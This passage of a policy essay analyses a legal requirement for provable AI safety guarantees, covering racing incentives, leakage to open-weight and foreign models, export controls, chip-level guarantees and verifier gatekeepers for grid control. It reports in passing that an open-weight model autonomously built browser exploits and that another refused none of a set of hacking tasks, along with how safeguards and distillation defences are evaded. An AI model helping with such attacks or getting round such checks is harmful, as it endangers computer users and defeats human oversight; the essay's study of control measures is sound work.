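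If developers could meet the requirement by spending more on safety and then continue at full speed, the result might resemble Gan's 53.6%. If they had to wait for a valid proof, the requirement would also limit speed, and the result might be closer to that of a common limit on research. In the second case developers would still race, but to obtain the first acceptable proof, which is a much better contest as long as the regulator's standard is demanding. If developers could choose their own specifications, they would have an incentive to choose narrow ones that were quick to prove.

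The benefit also depends on how much of the danger the guarantee covers. The two-developer game assumes that a verified system cannot cause a catastrophe. If each verified system still had a 5% chance of causing one because its world model left something out, each developer's expected payoff under the rule would be 45. At 10%, it would be 40, the same as in the race, and the developers would also have paid for verification.

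The models omit some factors that would help careful developers. Customers such as hospitals and power companies may pay more for a system with a guarantee, and choosing verified products for safety reasons would partly achieve what a legal requirement is meant to achieve. Courts may also make developers pay for the harm they cause. Either factor would raise the share kept by a developer that is the only one verifying its systems.

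The most serious omission works the other way, because the models assume that a common rule reaches every competitor, whereas a national law reaches only some. Any unverified competitor outside the law would return the developers it covers to the position of the lone verifier, who can expect 18 in the two-developer game and would have had 40 by joining the race.

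## Where unverified models would go and what could stop them

A guarantee requirement would bind only people and companies under the jurisdiction of the legislature that passed it. Most frontier developers are in the United States. If Congress passed a requirement, customers who found the verified models too weak could look for an unverified model abroad, and anyone determined to build one could work abroad. The amount of leakage would depend largely on how good the alternatives are.

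### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the easiest alternative to obtain, because anyone can copy their parameters and run them on a private machine. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model used the fixes to identify the flaws, then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at about $1,000 per version. The researchers ran the test offline and could not get the same result with Chrome.

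Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These models may have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attack on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

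A guarantee requirement could stop American companies from publishing more unverified weights like those of Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026. It could not delete the copies people already have or keep out new weights from abroad.

### Developers in other countries

Some customers would rather pay a foreign company for access than run a model themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If American law had kept Opus 5.5 and Astra off the market that month, a business could have switched to Kimi and got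 similar quality for half the price of Opus.

Some foreign developers do take safety precautions. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Z.ai decided for itself how much safety work was enough, and the released model could still attack Firefox.

### Rented chips

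Anyone who wants to train a new model beyond the law's reach needs advanced chips, but can rent them. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, yet Chinese companies have been renting such chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted chips into China, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

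Smuggling chips into China was always illegal, but the law was much less clear about renting them remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close what many saw as a gap in the government's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

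### Copying a stronger model's answers

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, they send a strong model many prompts, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. If the strong model is part of a verified system, the copy gains the model's skills but isn't covered by the system's guarantee. A network trained on the tank controller's decisions would learn roughly when to heat, but it would lack the gate, which is separate code.

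American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) describes what happened after Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the gap between open and closed models from more than a year to about four months. Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against distillation. For more than two months, no Chinese company released a flagship that attracted much notice, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. Many people took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, and the gap on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 12 points to 3.

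### How far behind the alternatives are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

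The lag grows between releases and shrinks when a new model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and fell another 29 days behind over the next 29 days. Earlier open-weight models had lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Other measurements of general ability roughly agree. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months from October 2025.

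In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, though they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

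These figures don't support the claim in Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap by June. The US government's testers at CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, released that month, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But the gap is only a few months, and a legislature might take longer than that to amend a rule.

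Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are, because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

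Raschka's measure has the opposite problem for judging a law, because it starts from the day a closed model became public, and the developer may have had the same capability in private for some time before then.

### When the alternative is better

Let L be the lag of the best unverified model outside the law's reach, and D the delay that a verifiable design causes. Users can find a better unverified model elsewhere if D is greater than L. By the same formula that turned extra computation into delay, the two are equal when the verifiable design needs

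k = g^(L/12)

times the usual computation, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute and L is in months. The table assumes tenfold growth.

| Measure of the lag | L | Break-even overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Open-weight average, general ability, 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Amazon Ergo, general ability, December 2026 | 6 months | 3.2 times |
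| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 times |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 4.6–6.8 times |

A design that doubles the computation would be slightly worse than Kimi but well ahead of Ergo. If the best verified models were weight-sparse networks, two to three years behind the frontier, a customer could download the weights of a model 21 to 33 months more advanced for free.

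The result depends on the growth rate. At a lag of three months, the break-even overhead is 1.4 times with fourfold yearly growth and 2.3 times with thirtyfold growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, better algorithms would have to contribute another factor of four for effective compute to grow tenfold a year. If they contribute less, the break-even overhead is lower and even fewer verifiable designs could compete.

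Hospitals and other customers that value a guarantee might accept a system six months behind, especially if their insurers require a certificate. But a criminal may prefer a model without safeguards even if it is worse than the verified ones. The break-even overhead therefore indicates how many ordinary customers have a reason to leave, but it is of little use for predicting misuse, which the open-weight models of 2026 already make possible.

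### Whether followers would slow down too

The comparison assumes that followers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed down. They might slow down too, because they read the leaders' research, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and learn from the leaders' products what is possible.

Suppose that each month of delay for the leaders costs the followers c months, where c is between 0 and 1. The verified models are D months behind where the frontier would have been, and the followers are L + cD months behind it. The followers are ahead only if

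D > L/(1 − c).

With a lag of three months and c = 0.5, the verified design can be up to six months late, which allows a 3.2-fold overhead. With c = 0.75, it can be up to a year late, which allows a tenfold overhead. c would have to be at least 0.875 to protect a sparse network that is two years late, and about 0.92 to protect one that is three years late. Even strong dependence would therefore protect only designs with a moderate overhead.

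Nobody has measured c, and the events of autumn 2026 are hard to interpret. She Zongming regards K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the theory that Chinese models get all their capability from distillation, since it improved after the defences were introduced. But two months is a short time in model development, and Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or found ways past the defences. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own inventions, including a new form of attention and a new method of adjusting the network's weights. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, although copying answers would not by itself produce a new architecture.

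Experience probably accounts for part of the followers' success. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest reason Z.ai keeps up is that it is very good at its work, and traces the company's series of models back to March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Yet Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If the leaders stopped finding those tasks, the followers would have to find them on their own, which is slower and riskier than repeating what already works.

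Other developers' dependence on American models could also weaken with time. If a Chinese developer overtook the verified American models, it would have less to learn from them, and other developers not covered by the law could learn from its models instead. The requirement might therefore slow these developers less in its third year than in its first.

### Conditions on access to a large market

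A government can try to extend its rules abroad by making them a condition of selling to its residents. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" after the European Union, whose standards many companies follow worldwide. They do so when making one product that satisfies the strictest large market is cheaper than making several versions.

That condition is hard to meet when the safety tax is high. Imagine a company that earns 25% of its revenue in a market with a guarantee requirement and 75% elsewhere. Maintaining a separate verified version would cost it 5% of its total revenue. Selling only the verified version everywhere makes sense if the company would lose less than that elsewhere, or about 7% of its sales there. If the weaker product would lose more sales, the company will make two versions. If the verified version costs more to build than the strict market is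 worth, the company will leave that market.

Companies also threaten to leave without intending to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 report that OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI rules. OpenAI stayed, but those rules did not require a proof of safety, so its decision is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a much more expensive requirement. The paper also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate AI, which would make it harder for a strict market to set the standard.

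Restricting market access works better on visible businesses than on downloads. A law could forbid banks, hospitals and cloud companies from running unverified models for certain purposes, whatever country the models came from, and most would obey. This would protect verified developers' sales in that market even when D is greater than L. It would have little effect on someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine, and none on developers who sell mainly to other countries.

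### Controls on chips

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lag, L, by depriving followers of computing power. At tenfold annual growth, each month added to the lag raises the break-even overhead by about 21%. Controls that lengthened the lag from three months to a year would raise the break-even overhead from 1.8 times to 10 times, enough to make several kinds of verifiable design competitive.

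The controls have kept chips away from China. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If national capacity alone determined capability, a country with about a seventh of the American capacity would be about ten months behind at tenfold annual growth. Kimi's lag of three months suggests that Chinese developers have made up much of the difference through efficient methods, rented chips, copying, or some mixture of these. The calculation is crude because it compares countries rather than the companies that train models, and because American developers use much of their capacity to serve customers.

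Earlier controls also had technical gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the 2022 rule relied too heavily on how fast chips could exchange data, so manufacturers could lower that speed on paper or sell chips with adjustable speeds. Developers could also combine many weaker chips. The controls were supposed to hold Chinese manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor made in China. The American government has since weakened the controls itself by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology expects to help Chinese developers build better frontier models.

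#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies the controls to rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

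"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One Nvidia H100 chip is rated at nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, together they would need about ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply. A single site below the threshold is therefore unlikely to be able to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together so that operators cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster into small ones.

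But the same 760 chips could serve a finished model to many customers, so a rule on computing power is better at slowing the development of the next unverified model than at limiting the use of the current one. The rule also formally removed an unenforced export category for AI model weights, so it does not restrict the easiest route, which is exporting the weights themselves.

The rule's effect on the lag is still unknown. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The effect will depend largely on how well suppliers identify the real customer behind a rental contract, which the Megaspeed case suggests can take investigators years. Chips already abroad would remain useful to anyone willing to ignore the rule.

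### Rules built into chips

Export controls can only influence who has a chip, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose controlling what the chip does. Their report for ARIA, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each powerful AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or stop it from doing work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

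Like Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, chips with guarantee processors could refuse to run a large model that lacked a valid certificate, in any country. This would work only if almost all powerful chips had the device and the governments concerned trusted it. Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial security chips are a poor basis for such trust because their makers rush new products to market and the designs may contain hidden flaws. They cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs either design the device together or each build their own guarantee processor, with the chip working only when both processors agree.

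They estimate that such duplication might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of a chip. If developers could buy 10% less computation as a result, the delay would be about half a month at tenfold annual growth. Most verifiable designs cause a much longer delay, so the cost of the devices is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Inspectors would also have to look for compromised devices. Suppose they examine one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If someone has slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 10% for 100 compromised devices, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. This inspection would probably catch someone secretly training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but it would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which may be all that someone needs to steal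 a finished model.

Aarne and Petrie would supplement random inspections by tracking chips, placing cameras and foreign staff in the factories, registering data centres, and having intelligence agencies look for secret ones. They accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect the system to control the most powerful models anyway. That is plausible for training but less convincing for use, because a stolen or published model can run on ordinary chips without a guarantee processor. Governments would also need to register or retire the large stock of powerful chips made before the system began.

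### Agreements and certificates between rivals

An agreement between the United States and China that imposed the requirement on developers in both countries would leave customers few strong unverified models to switch to. Each government would have to believe that the other was complying. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI claim that certificates would help, since rivals could check them without trusting each other.

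If an American developer offers test results to show that its new model is safe, a Chinese inspector has to trust that the developer ran the tests honestly, reported all of them, and did not train the model to pass. If the developer offers a proof instead, the inspector can run a small checking program on a Chinese computer and get the same answer as the Americans.

The inspector would still have to accept the world model and the specification. If the American world model is based on the assumption that a sensor never errs by more than 1 degree, Chinese engineers will want to measure the sensor's error themselves. The two governments might also disagree about which effects count as harmful, although both would presumably accept a rule against losing control of a power grid. A detailed certificate could reveal how a system works, and neither side would want to help its rival build a better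 model.

The inspector also needs to know that the certified system is the one running. Guarantee processors could help by reporting which program is on the chip, and formal proofs could make the processors more trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie think the processors' software and logical design suit formal verification, but the physical enclosure does not. Neither country could prove mathematically that there is no hidden way through the casing.

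Certificates also cover only the systems a government declares, so an agreement would need ways to find secret data centres and penalties serious enough to deter anyone from building them. Aarne and Petrie find that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but their analysis treats each country's options and the possible outcomes as binary. A real government might comply for years while preparing to leave quickly, which would be much harder to detect than an open violation.

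### Whether a requirement would hand the lead to China

Opponents of strict rules for American developers often argue that such rules would let China win the AI race. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other examples, including an official commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project and President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, the first country to build an AI system far more capable than people could gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so even a short delay might be disastrous.

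This is a serious objection to a requirement that would set developers far back. If American developers had to use designs that lagged by two years and Chinese developers kept their present pace, China would go from three months behind to 21 months ahead. America's defenders would then face attackers with much better tools for finding software flaws. The government could exempt its military and intelligence systems, but those systems depend on commercial research that would also have slowed.

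Abiri replies that governments are making a "Regulation Sacrifice" by giving up safety oversight for national advantage. Abiri rejects all three assumptions that the argument for doing so depends on: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development, and that the country is safer if it moves faster.

Abiri argues that a lead is unlikely to last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety rules gets only a brief advantage in return. This is a good argument for keeping safeguards that place little burden on developers. But rapid catching up also makes a burdensome requirement dangerous for a country that adopts it alone, because the requirement could erase a lead of three months.

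Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow development comes largely from environmental law, where researchers have generally found that regulation has small effects on competitiveness and gives some encouragement to cleaner technology. That evidence is relevant to duties such as reporting incidents or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but much less relevant to a rule that would force developers to use a design with 100 times the usual overhead. Anyone applying Abiri's argument to a guarantee requirement would first have to show that the safety tax is small.

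The dispute about security is less one-sided. Abiri argues that deregulation helps attackers with propaganda and hacking in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control in the long term. American developers' models could contribute to all of these, since thieves can steal weights and criminals can misuse public services. A guarantee requirement would reduce some of these dangers, but mostly for systems whose effects engineers can describe formally. It would do little about propaganda, and it would not stop foreign models from providing the same help with hacking or biology.

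Rendall and colleagues add that a race could provoke a war, because each side would fear the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that a country gains nothing from being first to build superintelligence if it then loses control of it. The risk of losing control changes the value of a lead, as it did in the models of racing companies. The less likely someone thinks control is, the less they will worry about which country wins and the more they will want to slow both down.

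They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American restraint might reduce the pressure on China to hurry, and Chinese developers would slow somewhat as the leaders they follow slowed. But if China is already determined to race, restraint by the United States alone would give it time to move ahead. They recommend improving safety both unilaterally and through cooperation. A unilateral guarantee requirement is reasonably safe while its overhead stays near the break-even level. Above that level, an American government would need either Chinese participation or much stronger evidence that the followers cannot advance on their own.

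## Requiring guarantees only for high-stakes uses

Requiring guarantees for all frontier models would be risky for one country, because the rule would slow down everything its developers make. A legislature could avoid most of this slowdown by requiring guarantees only for high-stakes deployments, in which a failure could kill people or disable critical infrastructure. Developers could still train and sell frontier models as they do now, but nobody could let one control a power grid or a ventilator without proof that its commands would stay within safe limits.

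### Why a narrow rule is easier to bear

The safety tax would fall on a small part of the market. If a developer earned 2% of its revenue from grids, hospitals and aircraft, losing half of those sales would cost it 1% of its revenue, which is a weak reason to move abroad. Moving would not help much either, because the rule would bind whoever operates the equipment. A power grid cannot relocate, and a foreign supplier would need the same guarantee to sell to its operator.

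Buyers in these industries also already want assurance, as they do when they buy certified aircraft or medical devices. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project on AI for electricity grids, reports that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting AI methods that work well elsewhere. The researchers are funded to develop guarantees, so they have an interest in this claim, but it is plausible because grid operators are held responsible for blackouts.

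In the two-developer game, a lone verifier kept 20% of the market but needed 44.4%. If grid operators refuse to buy unverified controllers, a lone verifier keeps the whole market. A law would add little while buyers are this cautious. It would matter more after unverified controllers had run for a few years without an accident. An operator under pressure to cut costs might then accept one, even though its customers would bear most of the losses from a blackout.

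A grid is also far easier to model than a conversation. Engineers know how electricity divides among lines and how much each line can carry, so they can state in numbers what the AI system must not do.

### Switching lines on a power grid

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching lines on or off, which changes the path the power takes. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) traces this idea back to 1980. Choosing the right switch is difficult on a large grid, so an AI system could help.

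Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a city over two strong lines and one weak line. Each strong line always carries twice as much power as the weak one, so the strong lines carry 120 MW each and the weak line carries 60. The strong lines can safely carry 200 MW each, but the weak line can safely carry only 50, so it will overheat within minutes.

An unverified AI model proposes which line to switch. The verifier's world model consists of the rule for how power divides and the limit of each line. The specification is that after the switch, no line exceeds its limit and the city stays connected. If a proposal fails the check, a simple controller lowers the power station's output until every line is within its limit, and a more expensive power station inside the city supplies the rest.

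1. The model proposes switching off a strong line. The other strong line would then carry 200 MW and the weak line 100, twice its limit. The verifier refuses.
2. The simple controller lowers the station's output to 250 MW. The lines now carry 100, 100 and 50 MW, and the city's own power station supplies the missing 50.
3. The model proposes switching off the weak line. Even with the station back at 300 MW, the strong lines would carry only 150 MW each. The verifier allows the switch, and the station returns to full output.

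The simple controller works whichever lines are on, because lowering the station's output lowers the flow on every line. It only needs the city's power station to have enough spare capacity.

As with the heated tank, the guarantee covers the permitted actions and does not depend on how the AI model works, so the operator can use a frontier model and later replace it with a better one without writing a new proof. Training the model takes no extra computation, so the design avoids the long delay that a network built for verification would cause. However, the guarantee does not ensure that the model's proposals are useful, and the system would remain safe even if the model proposed only bad switches.

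The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. If one of the strong lines failed after step 3, the other would have to carry all 300 MW, far above its limit. Grid engineers usually want a grid to survive the failure of any single component, which they call N-1 security. A specification that required this would have ruled out the switch in step 3 as well.

#### Good actions the verifier refuses

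Now suppose demand rises to 340 MW, so that the weak line carries 68 MW. Switching it off would put 170 MW on each strong line. That is safe if each strong line can carry 200 MW, but power lines carry less in hot, still weather, and the operator may only know that the limit is between 160 and 200 MW. A sound world model has to use 160 MW, so the verifier rejects switching the line off. The simple controller then cuts the station's output to 250 MW, and the city's power station supplies the other 90 MW. If that power costs an extra $40 per megawatt-hour, a rejection on a cool day wastes $3,600 an hour. Better temperature measurements would narrow the range and reduce this waste.

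Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured refusals in a related problem, where requests to send more electricity from solar power plants into a local grid must not push the voltage too high. Xia's strictest check refused 22% of the safe requests, all of which would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so the share would probably be much lower in ordinary operation.

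Some of these refusals result from using separate evidence. If the AI model and the verifier rely on the same faulty record of how the grid is wired, the verifier may approve a dangerous action. Xia's check therefore uses readings from meters that the AI model's data does not depend on.

The benefit of independent evidence can be large. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Two independent sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times would both miss it once in 100 million. But real failures are often related. Xia cites experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict, so a regulator should not accept the multiplication without evidence that the failures are independent.

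#### What researchers have built

Language models already propose grid actions in simulations. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one AI agent tries out a plan on a simulated network, another checks whether the plan solved the problem without causing new ones, and the system undoes any plan that made things worse. A real grid operator cannot undo a blackout, so it has to check a plan before acting on it.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) uses a program separate from the AI model to check each proposed action by calculating its effect on a standard test power network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. Rafy tested the check by replacing the language model with a program that chose actions at random, weighted so that most were unsafe. In 500 trials, the check blocked all 421 unsafe actions and no safe ones. Half of the checks took less than 0.18 milliseconds.

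The perfect score mainly shows that the code works as intended, because Rafy used the same grid model to run the check and to decide which actions were unsafe. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than those in the model, the check accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. Even with a 5% error, it accepted 10% of them. The verifier in the example avoids this by using the lowest plausible limit, but it refuses more actions as a result.

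Speed is a smaller problem. If the check also had to simulate the failure of each of the 20 lines, it would take around 4 milliseconds. A national grid has thousands of lines, and each simulation would take longer, so checking time could become a constraint there, especially when the grid must respond within seconds.

Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, tested a complete system with a fallback on a simplified model of the grid in the north-eastern United States and nearby regions. The AI model adjusted the output of 48 generators ten times a second. One check compared the predicted power flow on each line with that line's limit, and another predicted whether the grid's frequency would stay within a safe range. The two checks together took about 3 milliseconds. If either failed, the standard automatic controller took over.

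Shamseldein had trained the AI model on a version of the grid with wind turbines in place of 14 large generators. In normal tests, the standard controller replaced 0.78% of the model's proposals. On the original grid, it replaced 99.9%. The grid stayed within its limits, but the model contributed almost nothing. An operator who paid for such a system would keep the safety but lose the benefit of AI whenever conditions changed.

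The experiment is weaker evidence for real emergencies. The frequency check treats the whole grid as one machine, so it cannot detect regions swinging against each other. In 19 of 20 tests where a major line failed, the simulator could not find a solution, so the system's behaviour in those cases is unknown. The AI model's advantage was also small, because the standard controller already performed well and the AI model did not lower generating costs.

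### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to take such systems beyond simulations. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials (ARIA, 2024). The programme's leaders hoped successful examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

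These applications follow naturally from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises that paper and names passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as fields where the approach is already useful or soon could be. ARIA has since added many candidates, including medical devices, water treatment, industrial processes and vaccine supply chains. In some, the AI system would only recommend a plan and supply a certificate for it, while in others it would control equipment directly.

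In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA reports that one team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies to test its methods. This is useful preparation, but much work remains before a guaranteed system could deliver medicines.

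ARIA then dropped the second phase. The first teams may finish their projects, but the programme's new applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA also moved £18 million reserved for specialised AI models into tools for modelling and proof. The programme ends in late 2027.

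ARIA stopped before the second phase could test any guaranteed controllers, but its reasons for stopping still weaken the case for requiring guarantees. ARIA had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, at a time when dangerous models might still be kept from the public. It now considers that hope mistaken. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

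A law limited to high-stakes uses could withstand this setback better than a general one. It only requires grid operators and hospitals to keep unverified commands away from their equipment, which they can do even if dangerous models are available. But legislators would have liked to see a working example on a real grid first, and the programme is now less likely to provide one.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

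A narrow law must define the uses it covers, and the European Union has already written such a definition. Its AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The table shows the two groups of high-risk systems and their deadlines, as listed by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

| High-risk group | Examples | Original deadline | Current deadline |
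|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI systems | Critical infrastructure, biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | Medical devices, aviation, machinery, car safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A guarantee requirement should cover only part of the list. Critical infrastructure and the regulated products are better candidates than hiring systems. A biased hiring system can do serious harm, but it does not kill people or cut off their electricity, and people disagree on how to define fair hiring mathematically.

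Even among high-stakes uses, a guarantee is possible for only some functions. A manufacturer could prove that an AI-controlled drug pump never exceeds the dose a doctor has set, but not that an AI system reads X-rays correctly, because the manufacturer has no sound model of how every disease appears in an image. A law would therefore do better to list functions, such as "sets the flow of a drug", than whole products or industries.

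The current European duties include risk management, technical documents, automatic logs, human oversight and an assessment of whether the system complies with the law, but none of them requires a proof. Even so, the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment came less than a week before the original deadline for the first group of duties and moved that deadline back by 16 months.

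Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time, with mostly cosmetic changes. If companies struggle to supply documents and logs, they would resist a duty to supply proofs even more. That is a good reason to limit the duty to a short list of functions for which engineers already have the necessary models. A legislature could also use the period before December 2027 to agree on standard world models for common equipment, so that each company doesn't have to write its own.

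### Use, capability or training compute

A law could instead require guarantees only for models that are especially capable or took a lot of computation to train. The EU sets a computation threshold for general-purpose models, presuming that those trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. An American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

Training compute is easy to measure before a model exists, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that it is only a coarse guide to capability and becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but developers may have trained their models on the questions, and strong models soon get nearly all of them right. Toh and Jain prefer tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or computer attacks. These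 tests are more informative but more expensive.

Shamseldein's grid controller took about two hours to train on an ordinary gaming graphics card, which could perform roughly 10^18 operations in that time. That is one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, yet the controller could black out a region if someone connected it to a real grid without checks.

| Line drawn by | Small grid controller | Frontier chatbot | Main weakness |
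|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Inside | Outside, unless someone connects it to covered equipment | Misses harm from ordinary uses |
| Capability | Outside | Inside | Tests are costly and can miss abilities |
| Training compute | Outside | Inside | Tracks capability poorly over time |

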